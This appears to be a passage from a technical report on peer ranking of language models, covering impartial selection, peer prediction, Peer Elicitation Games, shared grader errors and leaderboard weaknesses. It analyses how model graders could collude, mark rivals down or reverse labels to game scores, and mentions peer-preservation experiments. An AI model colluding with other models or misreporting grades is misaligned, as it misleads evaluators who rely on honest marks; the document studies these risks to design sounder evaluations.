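Rewarding agreement instead is risky. *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games* (Chen, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) discusses an earlier method called the consensus game, in which one model answers questions, another judges the answers, and both gain when they agree. If the first model gives a wrong answer, the second can do better by calling it correct. The two may settle on falsehoods that benefit both, which amounts to collusion even without an explicit agreement. A developer can remove the most direct incentives to collude by leaving grading replies out of the training,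 or by using graders that it isn't training.

### Splitting the participants into groups

Under an impartial rule, participants can't change their own outcomes through what they report. In *Sum of Us*, Alon, Fischer and colleagues (2009) looked for such rules for groups that select k of their own n members. Each member can approve any number of the others and cares only about being selected. They measured the quality of a selection by the total number of approvals its members received.

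An impartial rule that uses no randomness provably cannot guarantee even a poor selection. For every such rule, there is a case in which it selects only members with no approvals, although someone else has at least one.

The argument is short for a group of three, A, B and C, when the rule selects two. If nobody approves anybody, the rule still has to leave one member out, say A. If only B and C vote, and only on A, there are four possible patterns, since each either approves A or doesn't. A tolerable rule must select A in the three patterns where A has an approval, because nobody else has any. In the fourth, nobody approves anybody, so A is left out. B's vote can't affect whether the rule selects B, so B's result is the same in any two patterns that differ only in B's vote. The four patterns form two such pairs, so the rule selects B an even number of times. The same is true of C. The total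 number of selections is therefore three plus two even numbers, which is odd. But selecting two members in each of four patterns makes eight selections, so the rule can't exist.

Randomization can avoid this problem. Alon and colleagues assign each member to a group at random, ignore votes within a group, and fill a set number of places from each group using only the other groups' votes. A member's votes then affect who is selected from other groups, but never its own chances of selection.

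With two groups, the expected total of approvals is at least a quarter of the best possible. When there is only one place, a coin toss decides which group supplies the winner. The guarantee is a quarter because, on average, half of the votes still count after the split, and the toss lands on the right group half of the time. No impartial rule can guarantee more than half for a single place. If there are many places and the number of groups grows with them, the guarantee approaches 100% of the best possible total. The method also works with marks when every contestant gets the same number of them, as in conference reviewing.

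In the three-model example, a split puts one model alone and the other two together. (This leaves out splits that put all three in one group.) If the three splits are equally likely and a coin decides which side supplies the winner, the chances of winning are:

| Marks | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest | 1/2 | 1/3 | 1/6 |
| B marks down A | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| B and C collude | 1/6 | 1/2 | 1/3 |

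Under this rule, B gains nothing by marking A down, but A is still harmed. B's chance of winning stays at one third, while A's drops from a half to a third because B now puts C ahead of A when it judges the two of them. Even when all the marks are honest, the best model wins only half the time.

If an evaluator repeats the split many times to remove the luck, and ranks the models by how often they win, the attack works again. B's share of the wins stays at a third, but A's falls to the same level, so B moves from a clear second place to a tie for first.

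A full ranking stays impartial only if the evaluator decides in advance which group fills each place. If two groups take alternate places and the two best models are in the same group, the second-best can finish no higher than third. Impartial rules are therefore better for choosing a shortlist than for publishing a full ranking. An evaluator could use them, for example, to choose 20 of 66 models for expensive human testing, where one or two misplaced models would matter less.

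The random split fails against a coalition, which raises B's chance from a third to a half and C's from a sixth to a third. Alon and colleagues prove that little can be done about this in general. When choosing k winners from n models, a rule that never lets two members both gain by misreporting together can guarantee at most k/(n − 1) of the best possible total, while choosing at random already gives k/n. With 12 models and one winner, these shares are 1/11 and 1/12.

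The evaluator can do better if it knows which models might collude. If it puts B and C in the same group, their marks count only for A. Since A is alone in its group, nothing that B and C report can change the result, and A and B each win half the time. This would work for entries from a single developer, but not for a secret coalition between models from different developers.

### Peer prediction

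Peer prediction is designed to reward honest grading. Miller, Resnick and Zeckhauser (2004; journal version 2005) developed it in *Eliciting Informative Feedback* for product reviews and similar ratings that nobody can check against the truth. Simply rewarding raters for agreeing with one another doesn't work, because it encourages them to report what they expect others to say.

Their numerical example also works with answers in place of products. Suppose that half of all answers are good, and that a grader gets a good impression from 85% of good answers and 45% of poor ones. When one grader has a bad impression of an answer, a second grader still has a 54% chance of getting a good impression. If graders earned a reward for agreeing, the first grader would do best to report "good".

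In peer prediction, software turns the first grader's report into a forecast of the second's. A report of "bad" becomes a forecast that the second grader will report "good" with a probability of 54%, and a report of "good" raises that to 71%. The first grader then receives

payment = ln(the probability that the forecast gave to the second grader's actual report).

The logarithm of a probability is negative, so this is a penalty, although adding a constant would make it positive without changing the incentives. A grader with a bad impression has an expected score of 0.54 × ln 0.54 + 0.46 × ln 0.46 = −0.69 if it reports honestly, and 0.54 × ln 0.71 + 0.46 × ln 0.29 = −0.75 if it reports "good". Honest reporting scores slightly better, even though the other grader is more likely to report "good".

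This result depends on the second grader being honest. If both graders report "good" every time, each scores ln 0.71 = −0.34, which is higher than the −0.63 that two honest graders average. Neither can gain by switching alone, because a report of "bad" would score only ln 0.54 = −0.62. Economists call this an uninformative equilibrium because the reports contain no information about the answers.

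In the first attack, peer prediction penalises B. If B has a good impression of A's answers but reports "bad" while C is honest, B loses about 0.06 per answer on average. Miller and colleagues show that the evaluator can multiply all the payments by any positive number, and so make the penalty as large as necessary. But the penalty won't deter a model optimised only for rank unless the evaluator subtracts it from the model's score, and then the ranking no longer measures answers alone.

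The coalition is a harder case because, with self-marks excluded, only B and C grade A, so software can check each of them only against the other. If both report "bad" for an answer, each receives ln 0.46 = −0.78. If B honestly reported "good" while C still reported "bad", B would receive ln 0.29 = −1.24, a lower score than it gets by keeping to the agreement. In a larger cohort, an evaluator could check each grader against randomly chosen models from other developers, which would make such an agreement much harder to sustain.

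### Peer Elicitation Games

Chen, Zhu and colleagues apply a newer form of peer prediction to language models. One model answers questions, and three graders label each answer correct or incorrect. The graders are not contestants, so their labels never affect a rank of their own. The software calculates the payment for each grader in four steps:

1. Divide the answers into two halves.
2. For each pair of graders, count how often in each half both said "correct", both said "incorrect", only the first said "correct", and only the second did.
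3. For each half, multiply the first two counts and subtract the product of the last two. This number is the determinant of the table of counts.
4. Multiply the numbers from the two halves. A grader's payment is the sum of these products over all the other graders.

Suppose that B and C grade eight answers by A, split into two halves that each contain three right answers and one wrong one. If both graders are accurate and honest, each half gives 3 × 1 − 0 × 0 = 3, and the reward is 3 × 3 = 9. If both label every answer as correct, each half gives 4 × 0 − 0 × 0 = 0, and the reward is 0. The method improves on the earlier scheme by removing the reward for always answering "correct".

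However, it also fails to penalize a grader that reverses every label. Suppose B does this while C is honest. The two never agree, so each half gives 0 × 0 − 1 × 3 = −3, and multiplying the halves gives 9 again. B now labels 25% of A's answers correct instead of 75%, but its payment is unchanged. If C also reverses its labels, each half gives 1 × 3 − 0 × 0 = 3 and the payment is still 9, so both attacks on A succeed.

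Chen, Zhu and colleagues prove that honest grading is rewarded more than any other strategy except a complete swap of the labels. Their theory rules out a swap by keeping each grader close to its starting point, but it assumes that the graders start out honest.

With more contestants, pooling their answers lowers the payment to a grader that singles one out. In a cohort of 12, any two graders share ten contestants. Suppose that three quarters of all answers are right, and that B reverses its labels only for A. Over many answers, B's payment from each honest grader that also judges A falls by 36%. If C also reverses its labels for A, the payment between B and C rises by 25%, but B's payment from each of the other nine graders still falls by 36%. A coalition would have to include a large part of the cohort before reversing labels stopped reducing its members' total payments.

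The theory also assumes that graders' mistakes are independent once the correct label is known. Even models from different families share some mistakes, so running the models separately doesn't ensure this independence, although Chen, Zhu and colleagues argue that it does. Their graders were closely related. Two came from DeepSeek, one of them a distilled version of a Qwen model, and the third was Qwen2.5-7B, which also wrote the answers.

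The method did improve accuracy on multiple-choice tests:

| Test | Best grader alone | Best earlier method | Peer Elicitation Games |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Easy (school science) | 90.4% | 88.6% | 91.8% |
| ARC-Challenge (harder school science) | 82.9% | 78.0% | 87.0% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 62.7% | 60.0% | 70.7% |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 17.4% | 18.1% | 22.5% |

The gain on MMLU is substantial, but the result on GPQA is still below the 25% expected from guessing. Much of the change comes from improvement in weak graders. On ARC-Challenge, DeepSeek's two graders rose from below 60% to about 86%, while Qwen2.5-7B gained only two points. The experiment is therefore good evidence that the method helps weak but honest graders combine their knowledge. It does not test whether the payments would deter misreporting, because none of the graders had an incentive to misreport.

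### Whether a payment matters to a model

Miller and colleagues assume that raters value the points they earn. This is plausible for people, who compete for status on review sites even when the points buy nothing. Alon and colleagues note that money would also solve the selection problem, since one could pay every unselected member what a place is worth. But a model in a peer ranking has no account to receive money, and it usually doesn't remember the run once it ends.

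Peer Elicitation Games avoid this difficulty because the models never receive the rewards. Software uses the rewards to adjust the probability of each grader's labels over ten rounds, without retraining the models. Calling this an "incentive" is slightly misleading because the adjustment works the same way regardless of the model's objective, which makes it closer to a method of combining votes.

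The points would matter if a developer used them as a reward in training. The model would become more likely to give the kinds of reports that earned more points, and the theory would describe where training might lead, including to reversed labels or tacit agreements. The effect of only promising points in a prompt is harder to predict. The peer-preservation experiments show that models can respond to stakes that exist only in a prompt, but those stakes concerned another model's survival, and a promise of points may have no effect. An evaluator could test this by offering the same graders points for honesty, no points, or points for lying, and checking their marks on questions with known answers.

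*Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision* (2026) uses peer prediction to evaluate models directly. A model scores well if its report helps an expert predict what other models will report. The method is meant to resist deception even when the expert is much weaker than the models. Because the score is the evaluation and not a payment, the method needn't assume that models want to be paid. But it does assume that the expert is honest. In a pure peer ranking, every available expert is also a contestant, so the evaluator would have to bring in an outside expert.

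## What agreement with outside rankings shows

The main evidence that peer rankings are right is that they resemble other rankings. Peer scores in Agents-as-Peers correlated at 0.904 with accuracy on TruthfulQA, and Decentralized Arena's ranking of 66 models correlated at 0.974 with Chatbot Arena's. These correlations are weaker evidence than they look if few models are ranked or their abilities vary widely, or if the reference ranking reflects the same preferences as the graders' judgments.

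### Agreement, order and single answers

Graders can agree with one another and still be wrong. In *Magis-Bench* (2026), a test of legal tasks at the level of a magistrate, four model judges ranked the contestants almost identically, with a Kendall's coefficient of concordance of 0.984 (1 means identical rankings). *Magis-Bench* interprets this as a sign of real differences in quality. That may well be right, but a preference shared by all four judges would produce the same figure. *Rankers, Judges, and Assistants* (2025) found a shared preference of this kind in search. Model judges put every search ranking made by a language model above "oracle" rankings, even though human assessments had put the oracle rankings higher.

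A ranking can also be right when many of the judgments behind it are wrong. One of the researchers behind Agents-as-Peers marked a sample of the models' answers by hand. Margalit and colleagues report that, across 540 answers, these marks had a correlation of only 0.520 with the average peer marks. Part of the difference from 0.904 comes from averaging, because random mistakes on single answers cancel out in a model's overall score. The answers were also similar in quality, with about 90% of those the researcher could assess earning at least 7 out of 10.

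Averaging does not remove mistakes that always favour the same contestant. Suppose contestant A gives the better answer on 70 of 100 questions and contestant B on the other 30. One grader picks the better answer 65% of the time and errs at random. It gives A about 70 × 0.65 + 30 × 0.35 = 56 votes, so A will probably win. A second grader is biased towards B's style and picks B on 30% of the questions regardless of content, but it judges the rest perfectly. It is right on 79 questions, yet it gives A only 0.7 × 70 = 49 votes, so B wins.

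Han and Kim (2026), in *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking*, measured both kinds of agreement on the same data. Five models judged 4,000 Chatbot Arena battles between nine contestants, and each battle already had a human vote. Cohen's kappa measures agreement on single battles, with 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement:

| Judge | Kappa | Pairs of contestants ordered differently from the human ranking (of 36) |
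|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 0.302 | 2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.266 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 0.217 | 6 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.202 | 6 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.052 | 15 |
| Majority of the five | 0.267 | 4 |

Haiku and Flash-Lite often disagreed with individual voters but still produced nearly the same ranking as the voters overall. Luna's ranking was close to random and strongly favoured Anthropic's models. Han and Kim predicted before the study that rankings would hold when the judge changed, and they reported that the prediction failed.

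A second judge was of limited help. On the 23 pairs of contestants where the human votes had a clear winner, Haiku and Flash-Lite always agreed. They were right on 22 and both wrong on the other. Haiku and Luna reached the same clear verdict on only eight pairs, and they were right on seven. Nobody could tell from the agreement alone that Luna was the poor judge.

### Similar models make similar mistakes

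Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, developed a measure of how far two models share their mistakes. They call it CAPA, for Chance Adjusted Probabilistic Agreement:

CAPA = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

Observed agreement is the probability that the two models choose the same option on a multiple-choice question, averaged over all the questions. Expected agreement is what two independent models of the same accuracy would reach. If their accuracies are a and b and each question has k options, it is

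ab + (1 − a)(1 − b)/(k − 1).

Two models that are each right on 80% of four-option questions would agree on 0.64 + 0.04/3, or 65.3%, by chance. If they actually agree on 85%, CAPA is (0.85 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653) = 0.57. Two models that give different wrong answers count as disagreeing. (The full version uses the probabilities that the models assign to every option.)

To test how similarity between models affects grading, Goel and colleagues gave 39 models 8,707 difficult questions, once as multiple choice and once without the options. Nine judge models then decided, without an answer key, whether each free answer from other models, including those in their own families, was correct. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, with an average correlation of 0.84. Better models also tend to resemble a good judge, but when the researchers controlled for accuracy, the correlation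 was still between 0.35 and 0.65 and statistically significant for every judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of answers from its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B as correct and 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, although Qwen2.5-7B scored 41% on the multiple-choice version and Llama-3.1-70B scored 51%.

The control is imperfect, because a model's accuracy may differ with and without answer options. But the result is plausible, since a judge without an answer key may accept mistakes that it would make itself. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) used each judge's own answers as the key and found that judges overrated models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones.

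Even models from different companies often make the same mistakes. Kim and colleagues compared 71 models on questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time on average, against 33% by chance. One Google model and one from the company Writer, which had no publicly stated connection, chose the same wrong option in 99.87% of such cases. A cap on each developer's votes would still have counted these two models as independent.

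More capable models share more of their mistakes. Goel and colleagues sorted 130 open models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in the same group from other developers. Similarity rose with accuracy on both of their tests, and question difficulty explained little of the rise. These models date from 2024 or earlier, but Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, found something similar in current ones. The errors of GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 had an average correlation of 0.56, compared with 0.20 for five small open models.

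Mistakes in the reference labels could account for much of the 0.56 correlation. The three models matched the labels on about 92% of the examples. Suppose that 4% of the labels are wrong and that each model independently errs on another 4% of the examples. When a label was wrong and all three models were right, the models would appear to err together. This alone would produce a correlation of about 0.46. The measured correlation depends more on label quality when the graders are more accurate.

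### How many independent graders a cohort contains

Suppose that n graders make errors of the same typical size and that the errors of every two graders have the same correlation, ρ. The variance of their average error is then 1 + (n − 1)ρ times what it would be if they were independent. The panel is therefore as informative as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent graders. When 12 models grade one another without self-marks, each has 11 graders. The table applies three published correlations to a cohort of that size and to one twice as large:

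| ρ | Measured on | 11 graders | 23 graders | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.21 | Ten judges built from five small open models | 3.5 | 4.1 | 4.8 |
| 0.39 | Nine judges from seven families | 2.2 | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| 0.56 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.8 |

The effective number cannot exceed 1/ρ, so adding graders like the existing ones soon stops helping. The middle row comes from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026), in which the judges decided whether one sentence followed from another. When all nine agreed, they matched the majority of 100 human annotators 90.9% of the time, but nine independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never all have been wrong together.

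These are only rough guides to a peer ranking, since ρ depends on the task. Assuming equal correlations made little difference in Kohli's study, where a method without that assumption gave 2.16 effective judges instead of 2.18. But a single average can hide an important difference. *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) warns that graders may share more mistakes on bad items than on good ones, or the reverse. The formula also requires the correlation between graders' errors. An evaluator cannot directly use the 0.609 correlation between graders' marks in Agents-as-Peers, because marks also agree when both graders are right.

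The formula also concerns noise on single answers. If the graders' shared mistakes help A on some questions and B on others, adding questions will cancel them out, but if the mistakes always help A, adding questions or similar graders won't cancel them out.

A higher effective number of independent judges does not guarantee more accurate verdicts, as Hossain and colleagues point out. Adding the five small models to six leading ones doubled the effective number from 1.9 to 3.8 and raised the accuracy of the majority vote from 90.0% to 91.5%. GPT, Claude and Grok alone reached 93.3%, although their effective number was only 1.4.

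Ignoring shared mistakes makes results look too certain. Hossain and colleagues repeatedly compared good and bad answers to samples of 100 questions. When they treated every vote as independent, 79% of the samples showed a significant difference on one test, but only 52% did when they treated each question as one observation. Margalit and colleagues calculate their confidence intervals by resampling whole questions with all their marks, which avoids this error.

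### What 12 models can establish

A correlation across 12 models rests on 12 data points, however many thousands of marks went into them. To find an approximate 95% interval, a statistician converts the correlation r into

z = ½ × ln((1 + r)/(1 − r)),

adds and subtracts 1.96/√(n − 3) for n models, and converts the two ends back. For r = 0.904, z is 1.49 and the margin is 0.65, which gives an interval from 0.69 to 0.97. The correlation of 0.538 between self-marks and accuracy has an interval from −0.05 to 0.85. With six models, as in *LLMs Judge Themselves*, even a correlation of 0.94 could be anywhere from 0.55 to 0.99. With 66 models, 0.974 has an interval of about 0.96 to 0.98. The method assumes normally distributed scores and is only a rough guide for rank correlations.

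The intervals for 0.904 and 0.538 overlap, but that does not settle whether peers judge better than the models judge themselves. Both correlations use the same 12 models and accuracies, so chance affects them together. *On conducting better validation studies of automatic metrics* (2019) distinguishes testing whether one correlation differs from zero from testing whether two correlations differ from each other. The small p-value that Margalit and colleagues give for 0.904 is evidence only that this correlation differs from zero.

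Williams's test answers the second. It also takes into account the correlation between the peer scores and the self-scores. With 12 models, its statistic must exceed 2.26 for significance at the 5% level. If the correlation is 0.3, the statistic is 2.16, which falls just short. At 0.5 it is 2.41, and at 0.7 it is 3.37. The advantage of peer scores is therefore probably real, but anyone claiming it should run the test on the released scores. The test does not remove the unfairness of comparing 11 graders' average with one grader's mark.

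A wide spread of ability makes a high correlation easy to achieve. If the errors in the peer scores are unrelated to the models' true quality, the correlation is

r = s / √(s² + e²),

where s is the standard deviation of true quality and e that of the errors. With errors of 5 points, a varied cohort with an s of 15 gives a correlation of 0.95. A group of close rivals with an s of 3 gives 0.51, although the graders are exactly as accurate as before. Adding a few very weak models would raise the correlation without making it any easier to tell which of the leaders is best. An evaluator should therefore also report how well the ranking matches the reference among the top models alone, though with so few models that correlation will be very uncertain.

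### Weaknesses of the reference rankings

Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, is the most common reference for human preferences. According to *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026), *The Leaderboard Illusion* found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model there and published only the best result. This inflates scores even if the voters are fair. If ten equally good versions have scores with a standard error of 10 points, the highest will on average be about 15 points too high. Closed models also appeared in more battles than open ones, which gave their developers more data for adapting to the site. *Leaderboard Hacking* (Fleisig, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) notes that Arena has responded and that the extent of these problems remains in dispute.

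*Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (Huang et al., 2026) showed that removing a carefully chosen 0.003% of the votes could change which model came first. Rankings from model judges were neither more nor less fragile in general. Deliberate manipulation is also possible. In simulations on Arena's public data, Fleisig and colleagues used strategic votes to raise models by up to 20 places. *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) estimated that an attacker would need about a thousand votes to change the ranking if the site had no defences, and the researchers worked with Arena's developers to add some. These studies are not evidence that anyone has distorted the actual ranking.

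Even honest votes are noisy. Han and Kim describe an analysis by Arena's staff in which 12 models judged 1,460 battles from 2026. When all 12 preferred the same answer, the human voter agreed only 60.6% of the time. The models may share a bias, or many voters may have chosen carelessly. Each battle had only one vote, and several people would have to vote on the same battle to distinguish these explanations.

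Human preference also differs from correctness. Haiku 4.5 matched the voters better than the larger Opus 5.5 did, and Han and Kim take this to mean only that Haiku's preferences are closer to the voters'. If voters and graders both favor confident, well-formatted answers, a peer ranking can match Arena's closely for that reason alone.

Grading against an answer key doesn't depend on taste, but it works only for tasks with checkable answers. The annotator for Agents-as-Peers graded answers to the models' own questions and scored 57 of the 588 assessable answers below 7. Of these 57, 34 had wrong or incomplete information about current events, including 11 that accepted a false premise about a conference. Neither TruthfulQA nor GSM8K tests whether graders without web search can catch such mistakes.

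### Changing the cohort

Adding a model to a peer ranking gives every other model a new opponent and a new grader. In Agents-as-Peers, it also adds questions. A model can therefore move up or down without any change in its answers.

A new model in a peer ranking both competes and votes, but an added opponent can change a ranking even without voting. Fleisig and colleagues added up to ten copies of an existing model to Arena's data. They chose the model that would help a particular contestant most, which was one that the contestant beat more often than its rivals did. Most contestants rose by one to seven places, and some by as many as 15.

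An evaluator can test how much a ranking depends on one grader by deleting that grader's row from the score matrix, keeping its column, and recomputing the ranking. Deleting the column too would mix the effect of losing a grader with the effect of losing an opponent. In the three-model matrix without self-marks, deleting any one row leaves the order as A, B, C. The evaluator can run the same check on a model family by deleting all of the developer's rows at once.

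If removing a grader or model family changes the order, the evaluator knows that the ranking depends on it. Even if the order stays the same, the remaining graders may share a mistake. Recalculating scores can't rule out a shared mistake either. When Margalit and colleagues corrected for graders' severity in two ways, no model moved by more than two places, which shows that the ranking is stable but not that it is correct.

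Comparing cohorts requires a fixed reference, and Margalit and colleagues suggest shared questions or anchors. For example, an evaluator could keep the answers of five older models and have every new cohort grade them. If the marks for those answers fall by half a point, the graders have probably become stricter. The older models would not need to grade anything.

Planted answers of known quality can reveal mistakes that the whole cohort shares. *JuryProbe* (2026) tests panels of judges on deliberately corrupted factual claims. In a peer ranking, an evaluator could take a correct answer, change one fact, and mix both versions in with the contestants' answers. Suppose that each of 11 graders overlooks 20% of the planted errors. If they did so independently, a majority would overlook only about one error in 100. If a majority overlooks ten in 100, the graders tend to miss the same errors, and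 the evaluator can check what those ten have in common.

Planted errors may be easier to notice than the mistakes models make naturally, so catching them is only weak evidence that the graders will catch natural mistakes. The evaluator should also plant answers that test the graders' preferences, such as a short correct answer beside a long one with a mistake. If the graders rate the long one higher, their ranking will favour models that write at length, even if it agrees closely with human votes.
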